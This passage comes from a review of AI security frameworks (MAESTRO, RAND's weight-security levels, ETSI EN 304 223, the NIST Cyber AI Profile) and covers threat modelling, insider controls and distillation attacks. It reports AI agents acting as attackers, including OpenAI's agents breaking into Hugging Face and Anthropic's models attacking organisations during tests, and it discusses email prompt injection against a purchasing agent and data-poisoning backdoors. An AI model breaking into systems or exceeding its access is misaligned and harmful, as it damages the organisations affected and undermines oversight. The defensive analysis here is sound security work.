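| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one server to another |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | A log reveals private data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to every other layer | An attacker takes over an AI security tool |
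| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |

Huang lists 50 threats within individual layers and five that cross layers. In one example, an attacker breaks into a server in Layer 4 and adds false data to a store in Layer 2, which corrupts the next version of the model in Layer 1. Looking for such connections is one of MAESTRO's six steps. The others are breaking the system into layers, finding threats in each, assessing risks, planning controls, and putting them in place and monitoring the system.

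*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, explains that agents are difficult to analyse with STRIDE alone because an agent can fill every role in a STRIDE diagram at once: process, data store, data flow and outside actor. Bishop Fox still considers STRIDE sufficient for an agent that only fetches records from an internal database, because an ordinary program doing the same job would face much the same threats. It recommends adding MAESTRO when an agent makes its own decisions and deals with outside services.

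A component or weakness can fit more than one MAESTRO layer. *Templates*, part of a guide to using MAESTRO, says that one component may belong in several layers, for instance when a tool's definition is in Layer 3 and the servers that run it are in Layer 4. Bishop Fox places excessive permissions under Layer 6 in one example and under Layer 4 in another. This does little harm if a team finds the problem anyway, but it could make two teams' reports hard to compare.

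Some of the lists also suit agents less well than expected. Huang mentions prompt injection only in a separate discussion of conversational agents, not among the 50 threats. Layer 6 is meant to cover security throughout the system, but most of its threats concern AI that a company uses for its own security, so few apply to a company without such tools.

Huang includes a ranking step, in which the team grades each threat's likelihood and impact and combines them in a risk matrix. But MAESTRO provides neither the grades nor a scale, so the team has to supply both. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO to assess a prototype agent that monitored computer networks. Their work shows that a team can use MAESTRO in practice, but not that it finds more than another method would.

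The two approaches overlap in practice. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, another part of the guide, includes a step for tracking critical assets through the system. A newer version of the framework, *MAESTRO v2*, which the Cloud Security Alliance opened for review in June 2026, has ten layers and gives more attention to governance, monitoring and the management of agents' identities. A team that follows an older guide should check which version of MAESTRO it uses.

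### Both methods on a purchasing agent

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to a shared mailbox and a payment card. The agent reads suppliers' offers, remembers which suppliers the staff prefer, and places orders of up to €500 without approval. The company rents the language model from a provider.

Using the Intel method, the team would probably start with the agent's inputs. Anyone who knows the email address can add to them, which may influence an order. If the agent saves notes about what it reads, the same person may also be able to add to its memory. These findings suggest two controls: the agent should not change a supplier or delivery address because of an email, and an employee should approve any note an email adds to the agent's memory.

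With MAESTRO, the team would work through its seven layers. Bishop Fox's analysis of an agent that books flights is a close model. It covers familiar attacks, such as stealing the credentials for airlines' booking services from a server. It also describes an airline that advertises a low fare and adds high fees, so the agent wrongly identifies its flight as the cheapest. Another problem arises without an attacker, when staff in different countries write dates in different orders and the agent books the wrong day.

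| Threat to the purchasing agent | Intel method | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions changes an order | Found directly, since any sender can contribute to the inputs | Found through broader entries such as tool misuse (Layer 7) |
| A false note in memory affects later orders | Found, if the team counts memory as a dataset | Found as data tampering (Layer 2) |
| Someone takes over the server and uses the card | Found, if the team adds card details to the eight types | Found (Layer 4) |
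| The rented model contains a backdoor | Recorded as an assumption, with reasons for trusting the provider | Found (Layer 1), but with no way to judge the provider |
| A supplier hides its real price in fees | Missed, unless someone has listed this as an attack | Likely to come up (Layer 7) |
| The agent misreads a date or a product name | Not covered, because the method concerns attackers | Likely to come up (Layer 7) |

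MAESTRO is more useful as a reminder of where to look, especially outside the company. The Intel method is more exact about who could carry out an attack and what access they would need, which makes it easier to choose a control. It is also clearer about the malicious email, which is probably the most accessible attack on this agent. The team could combine the two methods with little extra work by asking, at each MAESTRO layer, who can add to an asset and whether they can also read it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their approach with methods that start from attacks.

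Neither method determines which threat to deal with first. If the card has no spending limit, a takeover of the server could cost the company far more than one false order. If the bank refuses payments above €500 a day, the emails may be the bigger threat, because anyone can keep sending them. Neither classification prompts the team to check the card's limit, which is specific to this company.

### The agent as a source of threats

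An agent can itself be the source of a threat. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ENISA's 2020 list of attackers does not cover this possibility, and the lifecycle participants ENISA describes, such as developers, data owners and end users, do not include AI systems either.

A company should therefore enter an agent twice in its threat model, once as an asset to protect and once as a possible attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance compares a compromised agent to an insider, because the agent already has valid credentials and access to important systems. According to Bishop Fox, some organisations treat all their internal agents as insider threats from the start. This assumption is stricter than the one in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, which treats agents as well-meaning but capable of mistakes. The stricter assumption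 seems reasonable when an agent can spend money or change other systems. For the purchasing agent, it would mean keeping the log where the agent cannot edit it and letting only a person raise the €500 limit.

Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, compares the break-in with incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests. Both cases involved all seven layers, so a team that recorded only the affected layers would have the same entry for both. But Huang attributes the OpenAI case mainly to the models' pursuit of a goal and the Anthropic case mainly to mistakes in setting up the tests, and finds that they call for largely different remedies.

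## RAND's security levels for model weights

The methods described so far start from a list of many assets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, focuses on one asset, the weights of the most capable AI models. Sella Nevo and five co-authors worked out how much protection the weights need against increasingly capable thieves. They drew on records of past break-ins and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government security specialists.

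### Why the weights come first

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A rival who wanted to produce similar weights would need comparable computing power, data and algorithms. Someone who steals the file needs only computers to run it on and the model's basic design, which the file itself may reveal.

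The developer also cannot supervise how a thief uses the model. It can block a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack, but it cannot block someone running a private copy or take the copy back. RAND cites leaks of language models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

RAND also put weights first because they are easier to protect than the other assets, and a ranking by value alone might have been different. The weights of a large model fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and may attract attention, and few employees need to read the whole file. By contrast, the model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and much of the training data comes from public websites.

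RAND considers only theft and copying of the weights, so it covers their confidentiality but not their integrity or availability. It leaves out data poisoning, for example, because a thief would rarely need it.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks into classes by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time, money and access behind them. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one of these classes of attack.

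| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
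| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

Unlike ENISA, whose list of attackers is unordered, RAND assumes each class can do everything the classes below it can. Insiders fit this scale badly, because a disgruntled engineer may have no budget or hacking skills but already has a password. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a criminal gang, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company worried about its own staff but not about gangs would have to pick out the relevant measures itself.

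The classes may also have become outdated since 2024. They measure an attack by the people and working time it requires, and AI agents can now do some of that work. RAND warned that its estimates described the situation at the time and could change quickly.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
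| Misusing existing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the login system | 4 | Breaking its encryption |
| Avoiding the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training another model on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering the building as a cleaner |
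| Supply chain | 3 | Planting malicious code in a software library |
| Influencing people | 5 | Bribing an engineer |

Most of these routes have worked in real attacks, though not necessarily on AI companies. Some are cheap. For example, anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Only five of the 38 routes are specific to AI. Strong protection against one group of routes doesn't make up for a gap in another, because an attacker may need only one open route.

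For each route, the experts estimated the chance that one attempt by each class of attacker would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The target is a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 protection, and an attempt succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. RAND describes the scores as rough summaries of expert opinion, not exact averages. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states.

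RAND usually introduced a control against an attack route at the lowest security level where attackers score above 1 for that route. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five attacker classes, so the main defences against it start at SL3. Training someone to apply for a job at the company scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so it becomes a concern at SL4. RAND then adjusted the levels in further discussions with the experts.

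### A bribed engineer, level by level

A rival's agent who offers an engineer money for a copy of the weights can lie about the purpose. If the engineer thinks AI is advancing too fast, the agent might falsely claim that a leak would slow it down.

At SL1, only relevant groups of employees can open the weights, and the system logs who does. An engineer in one of those groups could still copy them. At SL2, the weights must stay on company servers and nobody can edit the log, which makes theft harder to hide. But RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

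The main change comes at SL3, where no employee can read the weights directly. Engineers have three other ways to work with them:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run their own code, but the system limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely in a room with no outside connections, from which they may not remove any storage device.

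At most 20 people can make full copies of the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company checks employees' backgrounds, screens those with access every six months and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases that led to a conviction, colleagues had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

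A company should calculate its own output limits from the size of its model and the number of accounts, rather than copy RAND's sample figures. If a researcher may extract one gigabyte a month, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years. But a thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed version can still work well. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which reduces the time to about eight years. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts in RAND's example could extract that part in two months. Those accounts could together extract 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, although RAND suggests elsewhere that the yearly total should stay below 1%.

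At SL4, the limits move from software into hardware and apply to every connection. Employees can't reach the machines alone or in pairs without further approval. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours so colleagues can object. The company vets people with direct access through a process similar to the US programme for staff who work with nuclear weapons.

At SL5, nobody works with the system alone, and employees with sensitive access receive physical protection in case an attacker moves from bribing them to threatening them. The company must also have eight independent layers of defence, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

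### An order based on attackers

A company using RAND's levels decides which attackers it wants to stop and then adopts all the controls for the corresponding level. It doesn't have to place bribery and other threats in a risk matrix or guess how much money a theft would cost.

The levels still depend partly on likelihood, because the scores used to place each control estimate an attempt's chance of success. The scores do not account for how many attempts a company should expect. A route with a 15% chance of working gets a score of 1, but if ten attackers tried it independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the total risk but does not adjust the levels for it. The omission matters most for amateur attacks, which are cheap to repeat.

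RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but a company that did so would not address a serious insider threat until it had finished SL2. RAND allows companies that must reach a high level quickly to begin work that takes a long time early, and screening staff with access to the weights seems a good candidate for an early start.

RAND does little to rank the measures within a level, though SL3 alone adds about 40. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which contributed most to security. They widely favoured well-built basic infrastructure and confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it.

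The security level a model's weights need depends on what the model can do and who would want it, so a company can't choose a level from the type of asset alone. The hospital's tumour model and a leading developer's language model both have weights, but an intelligence agency is far less likely to spend $10 million on stealing the hospital's. RAND leaves the choice of level to the developer and policymakers.

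### What Anthropic has committed to

RAND meant the levels to add detail to policies in which AI companies promise stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has such a policy, based on its own AI Safety Levels (ASL). It put the third level, ASL-3, into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 includes safeguards against both theft of the weights and misuse of the model. It is a different standard from RAND's SL3, so meeting one does not show that a company meets the other.

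Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old version committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. GovAI mentions RAND's security levels as an example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy requires protection against insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and mentions SL4. SL4 therefore appears to be a goal for the industry, not a level that Anthropic has reached.

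Anthropic's argument has some merit, because strict security slows research and a less careful rival could gain from the delay. But a thief needs to break into only one company, and the argument gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

Outsiders can do little to check such commitments. RAND says its levels are neither a standard nor a compliance scheme, so companies cannot be certified as meeting them. Its benchmarks require an outside firm to test the defences from SL2 onwards, but do not require anyone to publish the results. Anthropic promises regular reports on its risks but, according to Mowshowitz, has committed only to "work towards" seeking full public reviews of them by outsiders. A company's announcement that it has adopted a level is therefore weak evidence that its defences would stop the attackers in question.

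*SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns RAND's description of the highest level into a first set of requirements for data centres. If companies adopted these requirements, inspectors would have something more definite to check.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it without permission and without access to the weights.

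Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a model to reason.

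RAND had included distillation among its 38 routes. One of its SL3 controls limits the number of requests per login, but the campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which might look normal for a busy customer. RAND also suggested looking for unusual patterns across all users, which is more relevant here. Anthropic found such patterns, including shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skills. It has since tightened its checks on new accounts and shared information with other companies.

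The campaigns continued. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic later counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the figures are not evidence that the earlier measures deterred Anthropic's rivals.

Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so outside confirmation is important. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, provided some in September 2026 with a joint advisory on the distillation of American models. The advisory names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. That last claim is harder to assess because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, the published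 figures do not show how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

Distillation weakens the case for protecting weights first but does not defeat it. A rival who distils a model imitates only some of its skills and still has to train a model of its own, which takes expertise and advanced chips, whereas a thief who steals the weights gets the whole model immediately. For a developer mainly worried about a competing laboratory, monitoring customer accounts may now deserve as much attention as guarding the weights. Guarding the weights matters more against a criminal gang that could run a model but not train one.

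### Models that anyone can download

RAND excludes models whose developers publish the weights, since there is no point in keeping particular copies secret. One company's release does not expose another company's weights, but it can make those weights less worth stealing, because a thief gains little if a free model can do the same things. The value of a company's weights therefore depends partly on what other developers release, and the company should reconsider its security level when that changes.

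Publishing weights also removes only the need to keep them secret. If the hospital built its tumour detector on a downloaded model, it would still have to make sure that nobody had altered the file. RAND's levels help with this only incidentally. At SL3, for instance, a company regularly compares its security software with a trusted copy, and RAND notes that companies could extend the same check to the rest of the system.

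### Assets that get less attention

A company that treats weights as its most valuable asset may neglect its other assets. This risk is limited at SL1 and SL2, because most measures at those levels are general ones, such as installing software updates promptly and securing logins, that also protect data and code. At SL4, the company must also be able to show how its suppliers built the software it uses, but RAND warns that this would not reveal malicious code that a supplier had included on purpose.

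Training data are a more serious gap. A company could reach SL5 and keep its weights secret even if an attacker had already planted a backdoor in them by poisoning the training data. More guards and stricter output limits would not help, so the company needs separate controls for data.

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to discoveries about how to build better models. It identifies 44 routes to stealing them and again sets out five security levels. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on data output, which are central to protecting weights, would do little to stop an engineer from explaining an idea in conversation.

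## ETSI EN 304 223 and the duty to keep an asset inventory

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI systems, requires organisations to keep an inventory of all their assets, whereas RAND's security levels protect one kind of asset at a time. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the technology trade association techUK, the standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies.

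### Phases, principles and roles

The standard has 13 principles, which ETSI groups into five phases and divides into 72 provisions.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Teach staff about AI threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 |
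| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 |

Unlike ENISA's stages, these phases include retirement. A duty listed under one phase can also apply in others. For example, ETSI lists the inventory under the development phase, but an organisation has to maintain it for as long as the system exists.

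ETSI also defines five roles:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System operators put it into use and maintain it.
- Data custodians control who may use the data and keep the data intact.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are other people and technologies that the system may affect.

A hospital that built its own tumour detector would be both developer and system operator, and its radiologists would be end-users. Its patients are harder to classify, because ETSI's definition of affected entities covers those "not directly affected by AI systems", whereas a patient whose scan the model reads is directly affected without using the model. The wording is probably a drafting mistake, and it has little practical effect because the only provision about affected entities is a recommendation to support them during and after a security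 incident.

Developers, system operators and data custodians must each keep an inventory of their own assets. If the hospital bought its detector, it would list the product and its connections, while the vendor would list the training data. ETSI does not require them to combine the two lists, so the hospital might not learn that its detector was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

### "Shall" and "should"

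In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". For example, system operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of an attack. A hospital could therefore meet the logging requirement and still miss an attack that its logs had fully recorded.

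An organisation has to follow the standard's "shall" provisions only if a law refers to the standard, a contract includes it or a buyer demands it. Estonia's standards body lists no EU directive or regulation for ETSI's standard, so contracts are more likely than laws to make it binding. The standard requires developers and operators to investigate outside providers before working with them, and recommends checking that those providers follow the standard too. A hospital that required compliance with the standard in its purchasing contracts would oblige its vendors to keep asset inventories.

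### What the inventory has to support

Principle 5 requires a "comprehensive inventory" of assets that includes their dependencies and connections. The record of dependencies is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the hospital discovers that one clinic's scans had false labels, it needs to know which models it trained on those scans and where those models are now running.

Organisations must also have processes and tools to track their assets, confirm that they are genuine and manage their versions. Version tracking is especially important for models, because retraining can change a model's behaviour while its name and interface stay the same.

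ETSI requires system operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but only recommends being able to restore a "known good state". This may be because restoration is not always practical. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) acknowledges that restoring an earlier state may be impossible and that the developer may have to train a new model. For example, if a hospital finds poisoned scans after two years of retraining, every backup it has kept may contain their effects.

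Principle 3 connects the inventory to threats by requiring developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the resulting risks. They must repeat this work when someone adds or changes a setting at any stage of the lifecycle. This suits agents, since giving the purchasing agent a new tool would normally involve such a change. But a newly discovered attack doesn't change any setting, so the team would have to notice it through regular reviews, which ETSI recommends but does not require.

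Developers must also manage the risks from functions that a product doesn't need. For example, a company might build a text-only service on a model that also accepts images and sound. A useful inventory entry would therefore record what the model can do as well as what the company uses it for.

Once system operators have identified the risks, they must apply controls, taking account of cost and of how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. Some allowance is necessary because no organisation can afford every control, but this one still allows companies to consider only their own losses, the problem that ENISA described. When developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. This at least makes it harder to accept a risk on other people's behalf without their knowledge.

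### Hashes, sources and prompts

Under Principle 8, developers must publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. A hospital that downloads a model can therefore calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since the developer calculated the hash, but not that the model was safe to begin with, because a model with a backdoor also has a valid hash.

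ETSI requires developers to document the source of public training data, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. It recommends that they also record the exact web address and the time of collection.

The provisions on prompts are less clear. Principle 8 only recommends a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. Principle 2, however, requires an audit trail for the management of models, datasets and prompts. An organisation reading both would probably conclude that it needs some record of its prompts, but not necessarily of every change. Requiring the log would have been better, because someone can alter an agent's behaviour in seconds by editing its system prompt.

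### Disposal

Principle 13 requires an organisation retiring a system to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details", but ETSI doesn't explain which data are applicable. The hospital might want to delete its scans and weights but keep the logs in case a patient later complains about a missed tumour. It would have to decide what to delete asset by asset, and it could easily miss a backup that was not in the inventory.

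### What the standard leaves open

ETSI defines 19 terms, including "system prompt" and "training data", but not "asset". A team could assemble a list of assets from the provisions, which mention datasets, models, weights, prompts, interfaces and processing pipelines, but it would have gaps. For example, no provision mentions an agent's memory. ENISA's six categories would be an obvious supplement. ETSI cites ENISA's 2023 framework as further reading for four principles, but not for Principle 5.

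The standard also has no scale for likelihood or impact and no method for deciding which threat to deal with first. ETSI recommends that threat modelling cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference, but doesn't rank them. Indirect prompt injection isn't among its examples, although ETSI names it in the introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software.

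Two hospitals with identical detectors could therefore rank their threats in opposite orders and both conform to the standard. ETSI has much the same excuse as ENISA for not supplying a ranking, but it could have required organisations to write down the reasons for their own, which an assessor could then question.

### How an assessor might judge an inventory

ETSI describes a companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. TechUK reported that it was still in development when ETSI announced the standard. The 2025 guide gives a more concrete idea of a good inventory, although ETSI wrote it for an earlier version of the requirements and offers its examples only as suggestions. It follows four imaginary systems:

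| System | What to list | How to track it | What to back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Each version, training datasets, software libraries, interfaces, components for searching documents | Version control, with prompt changes restricted to data scientists | Prompts, searchable documents, access details, settings |
| Fraud detector | Each model's version, source, training data and retraining; software libraries | A model register, with alerts for changes outside the normal process | The latest clean data and model versions |
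| Language-model platform | As for the fraud detector | As for the fraud detector, with the weights in isolated storage | Weights, training checkpoints, settings, training data |
| Openly published language model | As for the fraud detector | A model register, with hashes to reveal unauthorised changes | Secure copies of models and training data |

The guide is more practical than the standard, but its examples focus on technical assets and leave out people. They also give little guidance on recording dependencies beyond which data went into which model. A platform that serves many other companies probably needs a fuller inventory than the fraud detector's, because a fault in its model could affect all of those companies' products.

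An assessor could use the table to check whether an inventory contained the right kinds of entry. Finding out whether the entries were true would require a different test. For the hospital, the assessor might choose the model that was currently running and ask the staff to:

- find its exact version in the inventory;
- name the datasets and borrowed models that went into it;
- identify everything that would be affected if one of those datasets were poisoned;
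- show how they updated the threat model after the last change of settings;
- restore the previous version.

The first four tasks follow from requirements, and the fifth follows from a recommendation. A team that completed all five would have a good inventory but might still spend its security budget on the wrong threat.

### AI bills of materials

Many organisations document their assets mostly by hand. ETSI's guide suggests automating some of this work with scripts and scanning tools that produce a machine-learning bill of materials. A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies adopted the idea to list the code libraries in their programs, and the AI version adds models and datasets.

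Two common formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can record a component's supplier, version, licence and hash, and its relationships to other components. CycloneDX can attach a "model card" that describes a model's design, training data, performance and limitations. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and can record which dataset a developer used to train or test a model.

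A simplified entry for the hospital's detector, based on CycloneDX, might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Machine-learning model |
| Name and version | chest-scan-detector 3.2 |
| Supplier | Hospital imaging department |
| Hash (SHA-256, shortened) | 9f2c…e71a |
| Derived from | open-image-model 1.4 |
| Training data | clinic-scans, March 2026; corrected-labels, April 2026 |
| Depends on | image-converter 2.0 |
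| Known limitation | Less accurate on children's scans |

If researchers found a flaw in image-converter 2.0, the hospital could search its bills of materials and find every model that used it. The same search would work for a poisoned dataset if someone had recorded the dataset correctly. Recording datasets is harder to automate than recording libraries, because a scanning tool can identify the libraries installed on a computer but usually can't determine from a file of weights which data produced them.

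The entry would look the same if the March scans contained a backdoor. It also doesn't show who can replace the model or what the model's output can trigger in other systems. When a model is rented, the provider keeps the weights, so the customer has no file to hash and may not notice if the provider changes the model without changing its name.

A bill of materials can record the result of a risk assessment, but someone has to do the assessment. SPDX, for instance, has a field for grading a model's safety risk from low to serious. For the tumour detector, that grade depends largely on whether a radiologist also checks each scan.

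### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine and recruitment, to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Their cybersecurity must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Article 15 doesn't mention an asset inventory, but a company would struggle to protect its training data and pre-trained components without knowing which ones it had used.

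Following ETSI's standard may help a company prepare, but it does not bring the legal advantage of a harmonised standard. The European Commission requests harmonised standards to support a particular law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the AI Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal.

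Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. In May 2026 they sent their members a draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, for comment. It includes a section on identifying relevant assets and a binding two-page annex called "AI-specific assets". ETSI's standard has no equivalent annex, so this one could give companies a firmer starting point for their inventories.

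The draft is narrower in other respects. CEN and CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a company would need another standard to deal with reused passwords, for example. They include a step for deciding which cybersecurity risks are relevant, but expect companies to consider the results within a wider risk management process. A separate standard covers that process, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists it as also under development.

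CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's harmonised standards, and by 21 October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. An online catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast date for their cybersecurity standard. The Commission would then have to assess that standard before publishing a reference to it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*.

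To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the final vote if members responded well to it, and that comments would then be held for the next version. If the cybersecurity standard skips that vote, a reviewer could point out a missing asset and the first edition would still appear without it.

Companies have some time to adapt because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would probably include the hospital's detector. Until the final standard appears, a company could start with the inventory that ETSI requires and leave room for any assets that the annex adds.

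## The NIST Cyber AI Profile and its disputed priority levels

ENISA and ETSI left each organisation to decide which threats to deal with first. The US standards institute NIST tried to offer more help in a December 2025 draft, which graded 106 security goals by how urgent they were for organisations affected by AI. Four months later, after complaints that the grades were unclear, NIST proposed removing them.

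### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) is voluntary guidance on managing all security risks, not just those from AI. It lists 106 outcomes, such as having an up-to-date inventory of hardware, and lets organisations choose how to achieve them. NIST groups the outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Asset management belongs to "identify" and covers people, services and buildings as well as data and equipment. A "community profile" adapts the framework to one sector or technology.

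Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) from NIST and MITRE drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. They drew on published research, expert advice and public workshops. They deliberately left "AI" undefined, so the profile applies to everything from search engines to agents.

The profile is voluntary for most organisations and has no equivalent of the inventory duty in ETSI's standard. But the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that customers, investors and regulators tend to see organisations that follow such guidance as more secure. The priority levels could therefore affect how companies spend their money.

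### Three focus areas and three levels

The draft has three focus areas:

- "Secure" means protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- "Defend" means using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts.
- "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails.

Each outcome has a separate grade for each area, which makes 318 grades in all.

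| Grade | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Among the most critical outcomes, which an organisation should usually address first |
| 2 | Moderate | Next in line after the high-priority outcomes |
| 3 | Foundational | Generally important, but perhaps less urgent |

The grades rank outcomes rather than threats, so a 1 for the data inventory means that the inventory is urgent. It does not mean that data poisoning is more dangerous than theft. Readers cannot recalculate the grades because the draft contains no scores for likelihood or impact. Megas and colleagues call the grading "a subjective exercise" based on expertise and observations in the field, and they expect organisations to adjust the results.

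The priority levels are also not meant to reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve. This makes them less useful to a small company, which might do better to start with a level 2 outcome that takes an afternoon than with a level 1 outcome that takes a year.

### The grades for asset management

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of hardware | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Inventory of software, services and systems | 2 | 2 | 3 |
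| Maps of network traffic and data flows | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Inventory of suppliers' services | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of assets by importance | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Inventory of data, with details such as their source | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of systems and data throughout their lives | 1 | 3 | 2 |

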